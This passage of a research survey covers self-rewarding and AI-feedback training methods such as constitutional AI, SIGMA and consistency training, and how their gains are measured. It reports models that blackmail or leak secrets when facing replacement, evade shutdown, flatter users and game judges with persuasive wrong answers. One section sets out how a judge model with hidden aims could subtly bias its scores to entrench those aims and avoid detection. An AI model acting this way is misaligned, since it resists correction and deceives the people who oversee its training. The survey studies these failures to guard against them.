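4. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

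In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against it. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without critiquing it first.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. A separate *feedback model*, usually a pretrained language model, reads both responses and a principle, then picks the less harmful response. If it gives response A a probability of 0.3 and response B a probability of 0.1, the training target is a 75% preference for A. Bai's team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the policy, as in RLHF. The policy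 doesn't score its own responses in this stage, so its reward isn't strictly a self-reward.

Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than models trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the team told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that engage with the question, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

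Too much training produced a mild form of reward hacking. The trained model became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. This got worse when the feedback model reasoned before choosing, because its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100% and the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

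Google researchers later extended RLAIF from harmlessness to helpfulness and summarisation, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that RLAIF's AI labeller applies a flawed principle as consistently as a good one, so training reliably passes the flaw on to the model.

### Training a model to reason about its rules

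Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules as well as the behaviour they call for. A reasoning model receives a safety specification and a prompt, and identifies which rules apply before answering. Supervised training then teaches a model to produce the same reasoning and answer without the specification in its prompt. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model with access to the safety policies. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* summarises the method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer.

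People write the specification but don't label any responses. In OpenAI's version, the model being trained can supply the reasoning, while several later versions use a different model (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026).

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. The January 2026 version replaces a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic says that Claude uses this document to write several kinds of training data, including example conversations, responses that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. This data can help train future versions of Claude, so a model's judgements may shape its successors. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain how the rankings contribute to the reward or report any measurement of their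 effect, and it warns readers to expect a gap between intention and reality.

### SIGMA: dilemmas, rubrics and verdicts from one model

In *SIGMA* (October 2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues tested how much a model can improve itself with little more than a written specification. The team, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, used Qwen3.6-27B, an open reasoning model, in every role. They adapted the specification from Claude's constitution and earlier research. Its eight sections cover safety, ethics and helpfulness.

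1. The model invents 935 broad scenarios from a list of 12 subject areas and three sources of danger: a malicious user, a malicious instruction hidden in outside material, and a misaligned model.
2. For each scenario, the model makes eight attempts to write a pair of prompts that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. It should help in one case, and refuse, limit its help or check first in the other. It also writes a rubric, a good response and some bad responses for each prompt.
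3. The model checks each pair. The good response must pass the rubric and the bad ones must fail it, and neither the rubric nor the good response may contradict the specification. The model must also fail at least one of the two prompts itself, so that the pair has something to teach. If a check fails, the model revises the pair and tries again.
4. The accepted prompts and rubrics become training data, with the original model as a frozen judge.

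About 95% of the attempts produced an accepted pair, which gave 14,274 prompts. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{rubric}}(x,y)\cdot R_{\mathrm{spec}}(x,y),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rubric}}$ is the share of the prompt's own criteria that the response meets and $R_{\mathrm{spec}}$ is the average of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts on the sections of the specification. A response that meets four of five criteria and complies with seven of eight sections earns $0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.70$. One that meets every criterion but complies with only four sections earns 0.50.

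The team trained two separate models, one with supervised learning and one with GRPO. For the supervised model, the original model was given the specification and wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The team kept the fully compliant response with the best rubric score, then trained the model to reproduce it without the specification. The GRPO model was trained on the reward above, which scored only the final response, not the reasoning.

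### What SIGMA changed

All the training prompts were single questions, but two of the safety tests, AgentHarm and Agentic Misalignment, have the model act over several steps. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks, scored by how far the model carries them out, and 176 harmless tasks that need the same tools. Agentic Misalignment makes the model an email agent that discovers it is about to be replaced, and measures how often it resorts to blackmail, leaking secrets or murder. InstrumentalEval has 76 scenarios that give a model a reason to evade shutdown, deceive people or gain power. In the table, a higher score is better only for AgentHarm's harmless tasks.

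| Training | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, harmless tasks | Agentic Misalignment | InstrumentalEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Constitutional AI, supervised | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3 | 50.0 |
| Deliberative alignment, supervised | 15.5 | 71.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| SIGMA, supervised | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Deliberative alignment, reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 36.8 |
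| SIGMA, specification score only | 26.7 | 78.1 | 16.0 | 43.4 |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 76.9 | 9.0 | 28.9 |

The drop on Agentic Misalignment is far too large to be chance. The supervised version's blackmail rate fell from 92.3% to 9.0%, and leaking stopped altogether. The AgentHarm improvement is less certain because the 95% intervals around 22.6 and 14.8 overlap slightly. The models lost little general ability. Accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell from 85.2% to 82.0% with supervised training and to 84.2% with reinforcement learning.

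Zhang and colleagues used the same model and specification for the constitutional and deliberative baselines, but with simpler prompts and no rubrics. The supervised deliberative baseline is the most informative comparison because it used one unfiltered response per prompt, so no verdict affected its training. It still cut the rate on Agentic Misalignment from 79.1% to 11.6%. Most of SIGMA's supervised gain may therefore come from something other than self-reward. The model already behaves better when given the rules, and training makes that behaviour habitual. SIGMA's clearest gain over this baseline was on Agentic Misalignment, where it lowered the rate from 11.6% to 3.8%. SIGMA also did better than STAR-1, a curated safety dataset that relied on stronger outside models. Training on STAR-1 left the Agentic Misalignment rate at 27.2% and lowered the score on harmless tasks to 65.3.

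Verdicts mattered more in the reinforcement learning runs. With the specification score alone, the harm score on AgentHarm rose from the untrained model's 22.6 to 26.7, which is within the margin of error. It fell to 16.4 for the deliberative baseline, which also trained on the specification score alone but used the simpler prompts. On SIGMA's own prompts, adding the rubric lowered the harm score from 26.7 to 14.9, a difference larger than the margin of error. The rubric score alone gave 16.1 but did little to improve results on Agentic Misalignment.

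One reason may be that general rules are too easy to satisfy. In a pilot, the specification judge approved every sampled response that the model had written with the specification in view. A rubric can include a question about the one fact that should change the decision. Checking and revising the tasks also helped. The misalignment rate was 20.3% after training on the first drafts and 9.0% after training on the revised tasks.

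The specification's content affected the results too. A version with only the safety sections reduced misalignment the most, but it lowered the score on harmless tasks from 76.6 to 66.8. A version with only the section titles had less effect than the full text, so the explanations seem to help.

Much of the improvement depended on reasoning before acting. With reasoning switched off, the supervised version's misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, though this was still less than half of the untrained model's 84.0%. The tests were also partly familiar. Agentic Misalignment differed in format from the training prompts, but it covers the same subject as one of the three sources of danger, a model with an incentive to protect its goals or avoid oversight. Zhang's team also notes that models may detect when they are being tested, so they may behave worse in real use than in these scenarios.

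### Training flawed models on their own answers

Zhang's team started from a capable commercial-grade model. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started from models that they had deliberately made worse. The two researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied *consistency training*, their term for methods that make a model agree with itself across different samples, prompts or internal states. Using seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they ran 602 experiments in three phases:

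1. They fine-tuned a model on examples that induce a particular flaw.
2. One of seven consistency methods produced training targets for new prompts, in most cases from the flawed model's own responses.
3. They trained the flawed model on these targets and measured whether the flaw had grown or shrunk.

They induced four flaws:

- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
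- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits a test, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model predicts that a restaurant review is positive because it mentions ambiance.

One of the seven methods is called self-rewarding, after the original loop by Yuan and colleagues, but it is much simpler. The model writes one response, scores it from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the text. Supervised training then teaches it to write both the score and the response. The method uses no preference pairs, and a low score doesn't stop the model from learning the response.

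The table compares it with two controls. In greedy self-training, the model learns from one unscored response, written by always taking the most likely token. In the other control, a separate reward model picks the best of several responses. The changes are in percentage points and cover models of up to 20 billion parameters, with one fewer model in the controls.

| Flaw | Rate before | Self-rewarding | Greedy self-training | Separate reward model | Runs in which the flaw shrank, all seven methods |
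|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +6.0 | −0.7 | +1.5 | 25% |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −1.5 | −7.1 | −6.2 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −2.7 | +1.2 | +1.7 | 50% |

Across all seven methods, sycophancy usually grew, while reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually shrank. Self-rewarding itself reduced sycophancy in only seven of 27 runs, but none of its four results is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A method that sharpens the model by picking the most probable of three responses reduced sycophancy in only four of 27 runs, which is significant even after correction.

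Africa and Mani suggest that training strengthens coherent flaws and breaks up unstable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When they compared the answers of an 8B and a 70B model to the same prompts, the KL divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

A model's size may change which of its flaws are coherent. In the 70B models, reward hacking grew in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment shrank in all ten, by an average of 22. Each combination of model and method had only one run, so this reversal needs to be replicated. Still, a method that is safe on a small model may not be safe on a larger one.

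### When a judge's choices make a flaw more common

Africa and Mani also derive when choosing responses by score makes a flaw more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is flawed. If the model writes $k$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, $S_{\max}$, then

$$P(\text{kept response is flawed}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big].$$

The flaw becomes more common if $\eta$ rises with the score and less common if $\eta$ falls. Suppose half of a model's responses are sycophantic and the judge always scores those higher. The highest-scoring of four responses is then sycophantic unless all four are sound, so the probability is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. If the judge always scored sound responses higher, the probability would be about 6%.

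In the experiments, a response's score had little connection with whether it was flawed. The share of flawed responses usually varied by less than ten percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, so selecting responses by score can't explain most of the changes. Africa and Mani think reward hacking fell mainly because the models trained on self-generated text. They attribute the rise in sycophancy partly to scoring and selection, because sycophancy did not rise with greedy self-training. That explanation fits their self-rewarding method poorly, because the method did not select responses and its result did not differ significantly from that of greedy self-training.

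A further test raises doubts about general safety. On StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 after the first phase to 0.113 after consistency training. The main text treats a higher score as more harmful, which fits what the benchmark measures, although an appendix describes the rise as an improvement.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

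The two studies are compatible. Qwen3.6-27B was badly misaligned in its behaviour, taking the harmful action in 79% of the Agentic Misalignment runs. But it could apparently recognise such actions as wrong when given a specification and asked narrow questions about a response, so its judgement was sound enough to correct its behaviour. Africa and Mani, by contrast, first trained the flaw into their model, and the self-rewarding judge had the same altered weights.

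The starting model made a large difference in their study too. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The usual training on human preferences seems to have protected the instruction-tuned version, even though the researchers induced the same flaw in it afterwards. SIGMA's base model had also been through extensive training of this kind. Self-judged training changed its accuracy after a user challenged its answers only a little, from 84.2% to 86.3%, so it did not become more sycophantic on that test.

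SIGMA's judge also had a clearer task, reasoning about one criterion or section at a time, and its verdicts determined what the policy learned. In the entrenchment study, the judge had 16 tokens to give one score, which had no effect on which responses the model imitated. That study is therefore better evidence about training on a flawed model's own text than about self-reward with a detailed written standard.

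A separate judge doesn't remove the danger, since sycophancy still grew in 18 of 20 runs when an independent reward model chose the responses. A written standard doesn't help either if it is a bad one, and Zhang's team acknowledges that SIGMA could reinforce flawed or narrow values in its specification. The missing experiment is to run SIGMA on models like Africa and Mani's, with a flaw that the specification forbids. Training should reduce the flaw if the judge still recognises it, but the specification might make no difference if inducing the flaw also changed what the judge approves of.

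### A judge with hidden aims

A more serious possibility than an unnoticed bias is a model that has aims its developers would reject and knows enough about its situation to hide them. Such a model could protect those aims by giving slightly higher scores to responses that serve them, or lower scores to responses that would reveal them.

Even a very small bonus could affect training. Suppose eight responses all deserve 0.80, but the judge gives 0.82 to the two that serve its aim. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the update is the same as if those two had scored 1 and the others 0, though someone checking the scores would see a difference of only 0.02. In practice, real differences in quality would weaken this effect, but a consistent bonus would still add up over many prompts.

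The risk grows with the number of roles the model fills. In a method like SIGMA, the model also writes the dilemmas and rubrics, so it could avoid situations that expose its aim, and it would approve the omission in its own checks. A model could also score responses honestly and learn which ones the judge rewards, without changing how it behaves when it isn't being judged.

There is indirect evidence for that last concern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that frontier models can choose to please a grader even when they know this conflicts with their developers' wishes, and that this behaviour trended upward over one production run of reinforcement learning. The paper hypothesises that safety training on a capable reward-seeking model may teach it to satisfy the grader instead of changing its values. It did not test models that grade themselves. Such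 a model might find its grader easier to please, since it already has the grader's knowledge and preferences.

Neither of the two main studies tested the argument directly. Zhang's team did not start with a model known to have hidden aims. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, but they expect it to be a coherent flaw, and coherent flaws were the kind that grew in their experiments.

The argument also requires the model to keep the same aim as both policy and judge, recognise which responses serve that aim, and favour them without leaving signs in its written reasoning. Narrow yes-or-no criteria make this favouritism harder to hide because a false verdict on a specific fact is easier to catch than a slightly generous overall score. A frozen judge can't acquire worse aims during training, but it keeps any bad aims it started with. People or an unrelated model could also regrade a random sample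 of responses. This would catch large distortions, but a bias of 0.02 could easily be lost among ordinary disagreements between judges.

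## Which design choices do the methods share, and how much of the reward comes from outside?

Designers of a self-rewarding method must choose whether to freeze the judge, which preserves its original flaws, or update it, which can introduce new ones. They also choose what form its judgements take, how those judgements change the policy, and what outside information to keep.

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 use different judges. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) presents RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward), in which a frozen copy of the model marks answers as correct or incorrect. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models together: a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them and a separate reward model that scores the answers. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has a copy of the model compare the model's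 own reasoning about sound recordings, and regularly replaces that copy with the current policy.

The table compares these methods with seven others, in rough order of how much direct influence outside information has on the reward, from least to most.

| Method | Judge | Verdict | Update | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Current weights | Majority vote | GRPO | Human-written questions |
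| Intuitor | Current weights | Self-certainty | GRPO | Human-written questions |
| RLSR | Frozen copy | Correct or incorrect | GRPO | A program's checks, used to refine a judging prompt |
| RECURSE | Current weights | Score from 0 to 4 | Similar to GRPO | Written criteria, and 100 human-verified prompts for deciding when to stop |
| SIGMA | Frozen copy | Verdicts on a rubric and a specification | Supervised or GRPO | A specification that people adapted |
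| Original loop | Current weights, renewed each round | Score out of five | DPO | Human examples and rankings, another model's prompts, Claude 2's choice of checkpoint |
| J-Zero | Separate model, updated | Numerical score | GRPO | A ready-made reward model as the first judge |
| CSR | Current weights and CLIP | Probability and image score | DPO | CLIP's score for each sentence |
| AudioRSI | Copy, replaced every 200 steps | Pairwise comparisons | GRPO | Correct answers |
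| Vision-SR1 | Current weights | Success at answering from a description | GRPO | Correct answers |

### Where outside information enters

In the original loop, the model computed every reward itself, but outside information influenced almost every other part of the training. Besides the 3,200 human-written examples and the human rankings, Yuan and colleagues used two other models. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had been trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2 helped them decide when to stop DPO. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared its responses to 253 prompts with those of the previous checkpoint.

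The loop probably did not need Llama 2-Chat to write prompts. When Yuan and colleagues asked M1, M2 and M3 to write them, each produced new ones in all 30 trials, although M2 and M3 also tended to start answering them. The judging examples were harder to replace, since the loop without them fell further behind the loop with them in later rounds. The team did not test the loop without Claude 2, so Claude 2's contribution is unknown.

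Outside information can also enter through the criteria. For SIGMA, people adapted the specification and set the format of every task. Zhang and colleagues told the model to write five to eight pass-or-fail criteria and two deliberately flawed answers for each prompt. In RECURSE, the judge learned to evaluate responses from a pool of 16 models, although no outside model supplied the reward.

Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as learning from "zero data" because the challenger writes all the tasks, but its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. With this judge frozen, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from an average of 44.9 to 52.7 on tasks with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 16.4 on open-ended tasks. Updating the judge raised the scores to 54.4 and 20.8. The frozen judge was therefore enough for about four fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and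 three fifths on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to choose the checkpoint they reported.

These methods can be compared by what people must keep supplying during training. Yang and colleagues describe five levels. At the first, people judge individual responses. At the second, a reusable evaluator takes over the judging. At the third, rewards no longer need human evaluation, and at the fourth, the model generates its own tasks. At the fifth, the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together.

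J-Zero would rank high on this ladder and Vision-SR1 much lower, because Vision-SR1 needs a correct answer for every question. But Yang's team points out that the ladder does not measure how much human knowledge a system starts with. J-Zero needs almost no further human input because its first judge had already learned from preference data.

### Should the judge change with the policy?

Simonds and colleagues froze RLSR's judge to keep the reward stable. Their main test was the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in calculating integrals. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote practice problems and solved them, and a copy with the original weights judged its answers. To make manipulation harder, they showed the judge only the text inside the answer tags.

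The policy's exam score levelled off at 43%, which the paper describes as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%. The exam has 20 problems, so even a gain of eight percentage points is fewer than two problems.

Simonds and colleagues think the frozen judge probably caused the plateau, but they did not test this by training the same policy with an updated judge. Another of their experiments suggests that a weaker judge does not always limit a policy. GPT-4o judged a different 7B model, which rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the team stopped because of the cost. A judge can check an integral by differentiating it, so it can help a policy that solves more problems than the judge does.

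J-Zero provides a direct comparison. The version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while the version with an updated judge improved through all ten. Chu and colleagues did not train the judge on its own scores. They used pairs of answers whose order they inferred from how the answers were produced:

- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering.
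- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

These labels were sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in training, preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round comparisons. This share was above half from the fourth round onward and later reached about 70–80%. For the other type of pair, Claude agreed with 88% of the labels in the first round, but agreement later fell to about 66%.

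Liu and colleagues found that, in RECURSE, an updated checker did far better than a frozen copy on difficult criteria. A fixed 27B checker did almost as well on those criteria, bringing the 9B judge to 73.1%, compared with 73.7% with the updated checker. The fixed 27B checker did worse on HealthBench (79.8% against 85.9%), but it gave the judge a higher correlation with human ratings on summaries (0.471 against 0.441). By the end of training, that correlation was 0.459 with the fixed 27B checker and 0.345 with the updated one. Training with a frozen checker was not always stable either, since accuracy on HealthBench dropped from 85.0% to 76.0% with the frozen 9B checker.

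*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) supports freezing the judge. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own changing majority votes, accuracy on new problems peaked after roughly 400–600 steps and then fell. In another run, the policy trained on labels fixed in advance by the initial model's majority votes. It reached similar accuracy, and training was much more stable. In Zhu, Jiang and colleagues' experiments with written scores, freezing the judge also prevented much of the deterioration in small models. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, freezes its judge so that the training target doesn't change, but leaves updating the judge to future work.

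Intuitor points the other way, since the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer but not an updated one.

The results conflict less than they appear to, because some researchers froze labels and others froze a scorer. A frozen label is a stored answer, and the policy can earn the reward only by giving that answer. A frozen scorer evaluates whatever the policy writes, so the policy can learn to write text that scores higher without being better. Updating the scorer removes this fixed target, but errors in the scorer and the policy can then grow together.

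Updating the judge therefore seems safest when its training also relies on evidence it can't change. J-Zero uses the way answers were produced as this evidence, and Moonshot trains Kimi K2's critic on tasks with verifiable answers. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), one model divides a task into subtasks, solves them and judges the results by rubrics it writes itself. The model learns to write rubrics only from verified outcomes. When the researchers instead rewarded rubrics for spreading the scores apart, which needs no labels, performance fell.

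### AudioRSI: self-critique alongside correct answers

AudioRSI, from October 2026, combines an updated judge with an answer key. Fan and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Amazon, started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes sound as well as text. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about recordings:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a question, each with its reasoning and an answer.
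2. A program gives one point for a correct answer and one for the required format.
3. The critic, a copy of the policy, hears the recording and compares the reasoning in every pair of responses. A response earns the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.
4. GRPO trains the policy on the total, without the usual division by the standard deviation.
5. Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces the critic, unless its accuracy on a training batch is lower than the critic's.

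Suppose two responses have the right format. One gives the correct answer but loses every comparison, so its total reward is $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. The other gives a wrong answer but wins every comparison, so its total is $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. A wrong answer can therefore tie with a correct one but never beat it. The critic's main role is to rank responses that are all right or all wrong, which can't be done with an answer key. If all eight responses are wrong, the critic still gives the most reward to the one whose reasoning it ranks highest.

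The team also uses the answer key to help select the critic, by measuring accuracy before each replacement. This is a weak safeguard because a batch has only eight questions.

The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 questions of MMAU test-mini, a test of audio understanding. The frozen judge was a separate model trained only on correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.2% |
| Correct answers only | 74.6% |
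| Correct answers and a frozen judge | 75.1% |
| AudioRSI, critic replaced every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| Every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

The answer key alone produced 9.4 of the 10.9 points gained, and self-critique added the other 1.5. Those 1.5 points amount to 15 questions, and Fan and colleagues trained each version only once, so the pattern across replacement periods may be partly chance. They also chose the 200-step period using this test. On three other benchmarks, AudioRSI beat training on correct answers alone by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points, which makes it more plausible that self-critique helps.

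The comparison is weaker evidence about freezing, because the frozen judge was a different model from the critic, and even a critic replaced every 1,000 steps could change several times in a run of up to 6,400 steps. Fan's team did not report a run with a permanently frozen copy of the initial policy.

Self-critique is also expensive. With eight responses per question, the reward needs 56 comparisons, because the critic judges each pair in both orders.

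### Which choices rest on evidence?

Some of the clearest evidence concerns the form of the verdict. In RLSR's experiments on the Countdown number puzzle, the policy learned to fool the judge with three of four prompts. With the most explicit prompt, it improved about as much as a policy rewarded by a program. In RECURSE, when a reward for self-consistency replaced the checker's written score, the judge's accuracy on difficult criteria reached only 65.3% and then fell to 56.5%. Liu and colleagues had already shown that a yes-or-no format inflated the reward without improving accuracy.

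*EvoLM* (2026) trains a model's rubrics along with its policy. Without a reward for writing rubrics in a valid format, the share of valid rubrics fell from more than 85% to 23%. Changing how often training switched between the rubrics and the policy, or where the preference data came from, altered the policy's results by only one or two points. Using one model as both rubric writer and policy worked as well as using two and halved the memory needed.

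There is less evidence about whether to update the criteria than about whether to update the judge. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a model to predict court judgments, compared a fixed set of rubrics with one that the team revised using the improved policy's responses. The revised rubrics led to better predictions on every measure. But the reward in both versions also depended on the correct outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether revised rubrics would help without it.

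How a verdict becomes a training update also matters, but researchers have tested only some of the options. Yuan and colleagues showed that training on preference pairs helped, while training the model to imitate high-scoring responses did not. Zhao and colleagues found that using self-certainty directly as a training loss led to reward hacking and collapse, whereas using it as a reward in GRPO worked. Controlled comparisons of DPO and GRPO with the same self-reward are rare. The choice between them seems to owe much to habit, since both 2024 methods in the table of ten methods use DPO and all the later ones use GRPO or something similar, except SIGMA's supervised version.

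A judge with a higher benchmark score does not always train a better policy, though researchers tend to assume it does. *EvoLM* tested this in several groups of experiments using the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2, and the version with the highest score did not produce the best policy in any of them.

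## How much of the reported improvement is real?

Benchmark scores can be misleading for policies as well as judges. A self-rewarded model may score higher because it writes longer answers or has learned the expected format, and it may have seen the test questions during pretraining.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 depend heavily on the length of the answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

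The team then fitted a regression to the evaluator's choices. It estimates the probability that the evaluator prefers model $m$'s response $z_m$ to the baseline's response $z_b$ on instruction $x$:

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general quality, $\phi$ the effect of length, $s$ the standard deviation of the length differences, $\gamma_x$ the instruction's difficulty and $\psi$ a model's sensitivity to difficulty. The *length-controlled win rate* is the average over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

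Suppose a model trails the baseline in quality by 1, $\phi$ is 0.9, and its response is one standard deviation longer. Ignoring difficulty, the model has about a 42% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 27%.

This correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. It also casts doubt on M3's lead over the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in the original self-rewarding study. Length control raises GPT-4's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% but would probably lower M3's, because M3's responses were longer than the baseline's.

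Length control is imperfect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects for length alone by design, so a preference for lists or a confident tone remains. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. The estimate also needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

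### Answers that persuade more than one judge

Using a different model as the evaluator doesn't guarantee an independent test. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B solved GSM8K problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. In three of five training runs, the share of answers it approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while its accuracy did not change significantly. It approved 54% of wrong answers before training and 75–82% afterwards.

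A Qwen3-4B judge that wasn't used in training also approved more wrong answers on two of these runs, 62% and 64%, up from 35%. Taking the lower of two judges' scores didn't stop the rise. The policy had apparently learned a style that leads both models to approve wrong answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that a policy trained against one model judge could get favourable judgements from another with manipulative text.

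The problem could be detected on GSM8K because the benchmark has an answer key. On open-ended tasks, a rising score from a second model could mean that the answers are better or that they are more persuasive, and only human judges or checks against facts can show which.

### Gains from random rewards

Answer keys avoid this problem, but a higher score on a mathematics test still doesn't show that the self-reward caused the improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. The random reward gave each response a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. The wrong-answer reward gave a 1 only to responses that matched an incorrect majority answer. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 49.4% by the following amounts:

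| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The initial model's majority votes | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced about four fifths of the gain that vote-based rewards did. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

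Models outside the Qwen family rarely benefited from random or wrong rewards. OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and some Llama models got worse. Shao's team also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others, although Zuo and colleagues had reported improvements for Llama-3.1-8B.

A habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B acquired in pretraining partly explains the improvement. The model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

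Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move the policy. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20% in either direction. Clipping blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.68, but it would block increases only above 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. When Shao's team removed clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

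Other researchers dispute how much clipping matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly reduces the variety of the model's output. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), that paper also finds the bias from clipping too small to carry a learning signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes the effect of random rewards to what the starting model can already reach and what the prompt brings out. It reports that the outcome of training an OLMo-2 model on random tokens with random rewards depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first.

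Gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues showed that majority votes carry information that random rewards lack, in Llama as well as Qwen models. But an accuracy gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone is weak evidence that a reward works. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

A simpler explanation, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that Qwen models had already seen the tests. The team gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

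| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, a sign of memorisation. Wu's team found similar signs in Qwen3 models. Many of the best-known results for voting and confidence rewards use MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024.

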